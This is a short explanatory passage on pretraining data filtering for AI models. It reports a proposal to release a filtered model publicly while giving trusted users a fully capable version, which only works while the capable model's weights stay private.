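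Precision matters less if different users can have different models. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer could make the capable model by training a copy of the filtered one on the removed text. This works only while the developer keeps the capable model's weights private.
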